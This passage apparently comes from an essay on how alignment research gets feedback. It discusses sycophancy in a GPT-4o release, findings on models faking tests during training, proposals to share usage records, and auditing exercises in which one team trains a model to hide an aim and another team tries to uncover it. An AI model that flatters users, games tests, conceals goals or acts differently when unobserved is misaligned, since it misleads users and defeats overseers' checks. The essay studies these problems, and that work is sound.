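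Customers provide feedback only on the problems they notice. If five of the ten assumptions concern visible behaviour and the other five concern what a model does when nobody can check it, the chance of success is 0.9⁵ × 0.8⁵, or about 19%. This is still nearly twice the chance without feedback, so a long-term programme may benefit from some product work. The benefit disappears if the product work takes so much time that the team never gets to the five assumptions about behaviour nobody can check.

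Real systems also reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI had no test for flattery before it released the faulty version of GPT-4o, and it concluded that real use would keep exposing subtle faults that its evaluations missed. Strauss and colleagues make the related point that researchers build benchmarks around failures they already know how to measure. Without access to Anthropic's real training tasks, researchers would also have had less reason to believe that its findings on test-faking applied to commercial systems.

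But access to real systems doesn't have to come with commercial goals. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies share records of how people use their models while protecting private details. Approved academics would receive limited samples, auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would want legal protection before revealing evidence of their products' faults. An academic with such records could study failures in real use without promising a better product, though running experiments on the largest models would still require the company's help.

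Researchers can also create feedback on problems that customers never notice. For example, one group can train a model to conceal a particular aim, and another can try to find it without knowing what it is. Because the first group knows the answer, the second soon learns whether its method works. A planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so passing the test doesn't guarantee that a method will work on a real system. But a method that fails the test isn't ready for a system in which nobody knows what to look for.
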